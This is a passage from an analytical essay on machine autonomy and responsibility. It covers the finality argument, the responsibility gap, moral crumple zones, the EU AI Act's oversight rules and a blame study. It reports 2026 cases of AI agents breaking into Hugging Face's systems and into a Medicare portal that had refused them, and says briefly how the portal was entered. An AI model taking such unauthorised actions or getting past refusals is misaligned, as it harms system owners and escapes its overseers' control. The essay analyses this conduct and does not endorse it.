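They argue that full autonomy, meaning complete independence and self-sufficiency, does not exist because nobody and nothing can perform competently in every situation. Even a Navy SEAL, whom people usually think of as highly autonomous, depends on his team, which depends on the rest of the Navy.

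This standard for full autonomy is so high that it is hardly surprising no machine meets it. A hermit is still autonomous even if he can't set his own broken leg. If no person meets the standard, the failure of machines to meet it is little evidence about whether a machine could choose its own goals or be free of anyone's authority.

The case that full autonomy would often be undesirable is stronger. A household robot may do many things by itself, but somebody still has to set its goals and supervise it, which is a different job from doing the housework. When a machine makes work more efficient, people tend to demand more work at a faster pace. A team whose tasks keep changing gets little help from a machine that does its own work perfectly but cannot coordinate it with anyone else's.

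Bradshaw and colleagues grant that some work, such as certain manufacturing jobs, suits machines that operate without people. NASA also had good reason to design its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft without human help, since signals from Earth would arrive too late in an emergency. But these machines only need to work without people for a particular job and length of time, which is much less than full autonomy.

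### Nobody starts from nothing

*Taking Turing by Surprise?* gives a reason not to treat total independence as the standard for autonomy. People develop their norms out of ones they already have, and rework them as they go along. Delacroix thinks some learning programs have a fair bit in common with people in this respect. In her view, Lovelace's objection that a machine originates nothing rests on the common but mistaken assumption that true autonomy requires starting something without relying on any prior norms. As an example, she mentions the French revolutionaries, who felt they had to begin a new calendar.

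Autonomy must depend on how far someone can rework the norms she began with, which is a matter of degree. It can't require starting without norms, because then nobody would have any autonomy, and people clearly have some.

Delacroix's argument also weakens a popular reason for denying that machines could ever be autonomous, which is that their goals come from people. Samuel thought that a machine's apparent intentions were really its programmer's, and Johnson and Verdicchio trace the chess robot's goal back to a human designer. But where a goal came from does not determine who controls it now, so an adult who learned right and wrong from her parents can still be autonomous.

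Delacroix thinks machines may revise their norms differently from people. People's habits are anchored in bodily feelings, and it often takes a real surprise to make them reconsider their morals. A machine without such habits would change in some other way, and might arrive at a moral outlook that people could not understand. She thinks this possibility is reason enough to doubt that autonomous moral agents are desirable.

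### Could a machine choose its own ends?

Many researchers on the long-term risks of AI believe that a rational machine would never change its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument:

1. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves the agent's final goal.
2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
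3. So a rational agent never changes its final goal.

If this is right, no rational machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense. The best-known illustration is an imaginary AI described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its makers tell it to produce paper clips, and it continues until it has turned the entire universe into them.

People sometimes change their ultimate goals, for example when someone gives up politics to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that such people never had a single final goal, only a mix of instincts and social influences that evolution left them with. Totschnig admits that this is probably true in some cases.

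His main objection is that the argument separates what an agent wants from what it believes about the world. An agent's beliefs affect what its goal means. Once the machine had used up all the paper and everyone who might use a paper clip, it might question whether another piece of bent wire would still be a paper clip. If it decided that the wire would not be, it would stop well short of converting the universe. Defining the goal in technical terms would not prevent such questions. Even a metre depends on physical theory, since scientists define it by the distance light travels in a vacuum, and the machine might come to reject the theory.

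Nobody can predict how a learning machine will come to understand its instructions. Totschnig infers that, for all practical purposes, such a machine determines its own goal and so has full autonomy.

A machine can be autonomous relative to its makers without being fully autonomous. If its makers cannot foresee or correct how it will interpret its goal, it is autonomous relative to them about what the goal means, but it may still be doing its best to carry out their instruction. Similarly, a judge who applies an old law to a kind of business that the lawmakers never imagined may surprise them without making up her own law.

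Totschnig's other argument does concern self-legislation. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid. He believes this argument is incontrovertible, but a person can understand a standard without following it. An atheist may know a religion's dietary rules and still ignore them. Bostrom's machine could likewise understand that nothing justifies its goal and continue making paper clips.

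Totschnig claims only that a fully autonomous AI is possible, not that anyone could build one today. He gives good reason to doubt that an AI's final goal would stay fixed just because its makers wrote it down. If he is right, people needn't fear an AI that pursues paper clips forever, but they also can't rely on one to serve humanity forever. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the article, has a more basic worry. His impression is that philosophers are trying to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he asks whether the attempt is meaningful.

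### Should anyone build one?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) treats full autonomy as a distinct category that developers should avoid. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance, and it describes four less autonomous kinds of system.

| Kind of system | What the AI model decides | What people still decide |
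|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how it runs |
| Router | When the program uses a function | How each function works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, according to Mitchell and colleagues |

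Developers control the code the first four kinds of system can use, so they can, for example, block them from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes new code might create a breach the developers had not foreseen. Mitchell and colleagues also examined 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and found that many of the risks increase as people give up control. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

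"Fully autonomous" is a misleading name for their top category. In their sample code, the agent writes its program in response to a user's request, so a person still sets the aim. It is also unclear which agents belong in the category. If writing and running new programs is enough, many coding agents already qualify, even when their users can stop them at any moment. If an agent must also be able to go beyond every constraint, no agent in a properly secured environment qualifies.

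Mitchell and colleagues report finding no clear benefit of fully autonomous agents, which is hard to reconcile with their own analysis that agents become more useful as assistants with each level of autonomy. Their evidence comes from product descriptions, surveys and earlier research, not from measurements of harm at each level. But their central point about safety is sound, and it also applies to agents that are less than fully autonomous. The less a developer restricts the code an agent can run, the fewer dangers she can rule out beforehand.

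### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Mitchell and her co-authors were working for Hugging Face when they wrote their paper, 17 months before the break-in.

These agents were independent of OpenAI in some important respects, so they might seem to be the best candidates for full autonomy. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they found their way in without a person directing each step. Any limits OpenAI had meant to set did not determine what they did.

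The agents still depended on OpenAI in other respects. The company had built their models, set them to work and provided their computing power. It could also shut them down, although this was of little use until it knew what they were doing. A machine that breaks the rules to complete a task may also still be pursuing the goal it was given.

The words "without authorisation" also presuppose that somebody had the authority to permit or forbid the agents' actions. OpenAI still had that authority after its agents exceeded it. In Ferreira's terms, these were delegated agents that violated their constraints.

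The agents were much more independent of Hugging Face than of OpenAI. Hugging Face did not help set their task and could not switch them off. It could only defend its own systems. Asking how autonomous the agents were, without specifying from whom, would miss this difference, which matters a good deal to a company under attack.

### When people are the components

People can also be parts of a machine that none of them controls. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) calls a machine social if some of its components are people who interact through a shared system, such as a website.

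In the ESP game, for example, a website pairs strangers at random, shows both the same picture, and rewards them if they describe it with the same word. They can't communicate, so each does best by typing the word most likely to match. The players want points, but together they produce accurate labels for pictures. Experiments indicated that 5,000 people could label more than 400 million pictures in a month.

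A video site that recommends what to watch next learns from its users' choices and steers them towards, say, spending more time on the site. Cristianini and colleagues consider the site and its users together to be an autonomous agent, because the combined system selects its own actions in response to its surroundings. The users do not have to share the agent's goal or even know about it.

Such a machine runs on human actions, so it cannot be fully autonomous in the sense that no human acts during the task. Cristianini and colleagues write that a machine's goals need not match those of its participants, but by "participants" they mean only the people who serve as components. This mismatch does not show that the machine sets its own goals, because its designers may have set them. No player set the goal of the ESP game, for example. It came from the designers, who wanted labelled pictures and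 wrote rules that would produce them, and who also have a part in the sociotechnical solution.

Cristianini and colleagues accept that designers normally set an agent's overall goal, but hold that a social machine can also pursue goals its designers did not set. They rely on the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does. If a video site reliably sorted its users into groups that hear only their own opinions, this would be one of its purposes, even if everyone at the company deplored it. But the principle would also make causing traffic jams one of the purposes of a motorway.

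It seems better to say that the company set a goal and got an unwanted side effect. The site may well be autonomous relative to the company in which videos it shows to whom, and so produce results that the company can't easily prevent. It could do this without having adopted any goal of its own.

### The definition in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines AI systems without settling how relative autonomy differs from full autonomy. It covers machine-based systems that are designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives.

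Recitals form the introductory part of an EU law and help people interpret it, but impose no duties of their own. Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with some capability to operate without human intervention. It adds that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

The learning version of the clinic's diagnostic program is therefore an AI system under the Act. The rule-based version probably is not, even if the hospital lets it order medication without human approval. The learning version qualifies mainly because it infers how to rank diseases, not because of how much it does by itself.

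"Some degree" sets a low minimum, and the Act does not define a maximum. The duties it imposes depend largely on what people use a system for, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can face stricter rules than a robot vacuum cleaner that works alone all day. The definition also does not specify whose involvement the system is independent of. This matters little for deciding whether the Act applies, but a hospital could not use the definition to determine whether its physicians or the vendor's engineers can change a ranking.

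An earlier EU definition, which Cristianini and colleagues quote, described AI systems as designed by humans and acting to achieve a given goal. It did not mention autonomy. Under Recital 12, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, but this does not mean that the system chose them.

### Does relative autonomy add up?

If full autonomy is independence from everyone in every relevant respect, a machine could reach it by gaining enough relative autonomy, first from its user, then from the company that deployed it, and finally from its maker. This could happen without anyone intending it, because each person might hand over one more decision for a sensible reason while nobody considered how many had been handed over in all.

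A machine that is independent of one person often depends on another, as with the clinic's program and its outside networks. It could keep gaining independence in this way for years, and there would still be people who could influence it.

A machine can also be independent of each person without being independent of everyone together. Cristianini and colleagues compare the users of a social machine to cogs because none of them can control the whole. But if all of a video site's users left, it would have nothing to learn from. Similarly, voters together decide an election that no single voter could swing. To show that a machine is fully autonomous, one would have to consider every group that could act together, including governments, and it is often hard to know in advance whether a group could.

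Even a machine that passed this test would not be fully autonomous in every sense. A wild fox comes close to passing, since it does nearly everything without human direction and pursues ends that no person gave it. But few people would say that it gives itself laws, as Kant's kind of autonomy requires, and more independence would not bring it any closer to doing so. Johnson and Verdicchio note that this kind of autonomy has traditionally distinguished humans from other animals.

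People can also lose control of a machine without losing their authority over it. If a space probe's radio fails, its engineers can no longer steer it or switch it off, but no one has revoked their authority to do so. If the radio started working again, they could resume giving it orders without anyone's permission.

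## Who is responsible when nobody fully controls the machine

Few people would blame a space probe's engineers for where it drifts after its radio fails through no fault of theirs. If responsibility disappears along with control, a machine that nobody fully controls could do harm for which nobody is responsible.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of this argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has three steps:

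1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires her to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things a learning machine does.
3. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias thinks that the manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. It describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

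No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually find the best way to serve the building. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors first, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

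Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. He worries that such cases will multiply as people come to depend on learning machines.

He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his first premise harder to defend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple form of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. For example, a law can make a dog's owner pay for a bite she could not have foreseen. The premise is therefore much more plausible for blame and punishment than for who has to pay.

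People are sometimes blamed for harm that they did not foresee and could not prevent when it happened. A driver who never has her brakes checked may not know that they are worn, and she cannot stop the car when they fail. People still blame her, because she could have found out.

The second premise is true of many individual results. Nobody at the lift company chose to leave the executive waiting, for example. But Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing how well 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. Responsibility rarely requires such a guarantee. A landlord who knows that one in fifty boilers of a certain make leaks carbon monoxide cannot tell whether the one he buys will leak, but he is responsible for the consequences if he installs it next to a bedroom.

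### One wrong diagnosis

Suppose the clinic uses the learning version of its diagnostic program, and a woman comes in with chest pain. The program ranks a strained muscle first and a blood clot in the lung ninth, because it has learned from one department's carelessly kept records that such patients nearly always have strained muscles. The physician sends her home with painkillers. Two days later, she collapses from a clot.

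According to Matthias's argument, nobody is responsible for the ranking. The engineers never saw the records, the hospital did not know what the program had learned from them, and the physician could not tell why the clot was so far down the list.

This does not excuse the physician if any competent colleague would have checked for a clot regardless of the list. Matthias rejects the idea that an expert should verify the results of a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, because the program is meant for remote areas without experts. The clinic does have a physician, and she decided to send the patient home.

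The hospital also had full control over its decision to use a program it knew to be unpredictable. It could have bought the rule-based version, or frozen the learning one and tested it. Since it let the program keep changing without checking the results, it seems responsible for the risk it exposed the patient to.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He also thinks society as a whole decides to accept the risks of something like the lung-cancer program. He is right that choosing a risk differs from choosing a result, but people hold a drunk driver responsible for injuring a cyclist he did not choose to hit, because he chose to drive.

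The reply works less well if the risk was worth taking. Suppose the hospital had tested the program carefully, kept checking it, and found that it missed half as many clots as physicians did without it. Then the hospital was right to use it, and perhaps nobody is to blame for the woman's collapse. This leaves a gap, but a smaller and more familiar one than Matthias describes. Physicians made blameless mistakes long before they had computers, and a hospital can compensate a patient even if it did nothing wrong.

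### Sharing responsibility

Another way to close the gap is to divide responsibility among the participants in proportion to the control each had. The physician could have ordered a scan, the hospital could have kept the careless records out of the program, and the engineers could have added a warning for when a dangerous disease dropped down the list.

It is sensible to divide compensation according to how much control each party had. If a patient is owed €200,000 and the hospital had half of the control, with the rest split equally between the physician and the vendor, the hospital would pay €100,000 and the others €50,000 each. The shares have to add up to the full amount because the patient needs all of it.

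Shares of blame do not have to add up to a fixed total. If all three participants had very little control, each deserves very little blame, and the total may seem far too small for the harm. Sharing responsibility can therefore cover the patient's costs while leaving much of Matthias's responsibility gap in place.

Each participant's share of responsibility must also reflect the control it ought to have had. Otherwise the hospital could reduce its share by never looking at what the program had learned, and the vendor could reduce its own by selling a program that nobody can control.

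### Tracking and tracing

People may not need to direct a machine from moment to moment to be in control of it in the sense that matters for responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed this idea in response to the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed account of what it was. They drew on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose notion of control also inspired Matthias. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions:

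- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

A person can be involved in a process without controlling it. Somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, has too little information and too few options to control the process.

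In the clinic, whether a program tracks physicians' reasons depends on how it ranks diseases. Physicians want to know about a possible clot even when a strained muscle is much likelier, because a missed clot can kill the patient and an unnecessary scan usually just takes an afternoon. A program that moves dangerous diseases up the list responds to this reason, even though nobody chose the order for any particular patient, while one that ranks diseases only by how often they appear in past records does not. The designers of Matthias's lung-cancer program made it err towards false alarms because they considered a missed cancer worse, so it follows their reasons even though nobody controls its individual results.

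Tracing requires a person who can understand what the program can do and that others may rightly hold her accountable for it, so putting a name on a form is not enough. The hospital could meet this condition by appointing a senior physician who knew how the program changed, tested it every month on cases with known diagnoses, and had the power to withdraw it. She would not have to see each patient's list. If the hospital appointed nobody, and the engineers knew nothing about the clinic's patients, there might be no such person.

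The two conditions are more useful for setting up the clinic than for assigning blame afterwards. If the program does not meet them, the hospital should not be using it and is easier to criticise for doing so. If the program meets them and still misses the clot, the senior physician has to explain what happened, but she may have done nothing wrong. It is also unclear whose reasons the program should follow when people's reasons conflict. A hospital short of money might want fewer scans than its physicians do.

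### The nearest human takes the blame

Matthias feared that there would be nobody to hold responsible, but in practice people may blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator is the nearest human, so she takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, and this protects the system.

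One of Elish's two main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes could not replace the water, because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

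The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. So they turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. People usually used "human failures" to mean the operators' mistakes, but the term also fits the failures of the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and of the people who designed the control room.

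Her other case is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots did not understand how the automation would respond. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and many of the usual protections against pilot error switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings lost lift, and he needed to push the nose down to recover. But the nose was soon so high that the computer classed the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the readings became plausible and the warning started again. The two pilots' sticks were not linked, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back without either knowing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

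The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish argues that pilots get blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

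Elish argues that the operators and pilots received more blame than their control warranted, not that they made no mistakes. It would be hard to claim that they made none, because lowering the nose is a basic response to a stall, and she accepts that the pilots had enough information to react. Two well-known accidents and a selection of headlines cannot show how often people are blamed this way, and Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry.

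In the clinic, the physician is the obvious crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a system she only partly controls, because the patient met only her and she signed the discharge form. People might learn about the careless records only if somebody investigated the program.

### Whom people blame when an AI chooses the means

People do not always blame the nearest human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants from the United Kingdom and the United States to judge an invented case in which an AI system stole money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

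In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a scenario. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, she told it only to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI also chose the goal of making money, because it had worked out that money would give it more influence over society.

| What the AI chose | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
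|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings changed greatly when the AI chose the means, but participants' causality ratings did not change significantly again when it also chose the goal. If the ratings depended only on the AI's autonomy, they should have changed again in the third version.

Autonomy may not fully explain even the first change. The user is a criminal in the first version but asks for something innocent in the second, which alone would probably have reduced the user's blame. The AI hacked the accounts in both versions, yet its blame rose from 47 to 74, which is better evidence that its independence mattered.

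Participants judged humans more harshly for doing the same thing. When an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the accounts, the human's causal rating was about 92, compared with 80 for the AI when the roles were reversed. Another experiment added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause as the AI. They rated the user lower than in the story without a developer, but their view of the AI hardly changed.

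These results seem to conflict with Elish's cases, but the participants knew exactly what everyone had contributed, which the public seldom does after an accident. The user had also made no visible mistake. The ratings describe how people judged a short story, so a rating of 74 does not make the AI responsible. An AI cannot repay the bank's customers, so a court would still have to decide which of the humans should.

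### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent acted similarly to the one in the second version of the story. OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

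The Medicare web portal had refused an OpenAI agent some of the information it sought. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent found a way to send the server instructions through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

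Documents that the government released in November show how slowly the news travelled. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing old tests. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
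| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach. |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from Albanese. |

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he attributed the use of the generic inbox to staff treating the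 breach as a technical matter and looking for technical contacts.

The delay involves no responsibility gap, because OpenAI's staff, rather than a machine, decided when to report the breach. They knew of it for at least 29 days before they wrote to anyone in Australia. Services Australia is responsible for a smaller part of the delay, since it took a day and a half to notice the email and several more days to inform the Prime Minister's office.

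The break-in is a better test of Matthias's argument, because nobody told the agent to do it. But OpenAI was the agent's maker, deployer and user, so it shared control with no other company. It chose to give internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. So OpenAI could have had more control in June than it did. But the alarm evidently did not prevent the later hack, and a website's owner would want more than faster notice.

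Services Australia is responsible for the portal's weakness and for failing to detect the intrusion, but this does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility much, just as a shop's poor lock does not excuse a burglar.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* reports that the government plans a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory incident reporting, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although some news reports said it would be introduced. The government did not publish the review's findings. It expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

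The review also proposed considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, the offence would apply to a company that develops an AI model that does harmful things, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company had chosen the harmful act. The offence would write the argument about deploying an unpredictable machine into law, but would not punish a company that had taken reasonable steps.

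OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but that does not follow from the police's explanation.

### What the EU asks of human overseers

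The EU's AI Act tries to secure human control before anything goes wrong. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and other problems;
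- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to the clinic's program if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

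Article 14 requires the physician overseeing the program to know what it is bad at, but not how it weighs symptoms. It also doesn't require her to understand every result and catch every mistake, which nobody could do. If the program no longer learns, the vendor could tell her its weaknesses, for example that it misses one clot in twenty. If it keeps learning, the hospital would have to keep testing it.

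The physician can easily disregard a list before anything happens to the patient. Someone overseeing a fast AI agent may be unable to reverse what it has already done, so to comply, its maker might have to build in a pause before irreversible actions.

The duty to stay aware of over-reliance is the easiest to meet on paper and probably the least effective, since training does little to prevent complacency. A hospital would do better to insert test cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the physicians catch.

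Article 14 mainly binds makers, and the Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the clinic named the physician as overseer but gave her ten minutes per patient, no test results and no power to withdraw the program, it would not have met that requirement, though it could still blame her when the program missed a clot.
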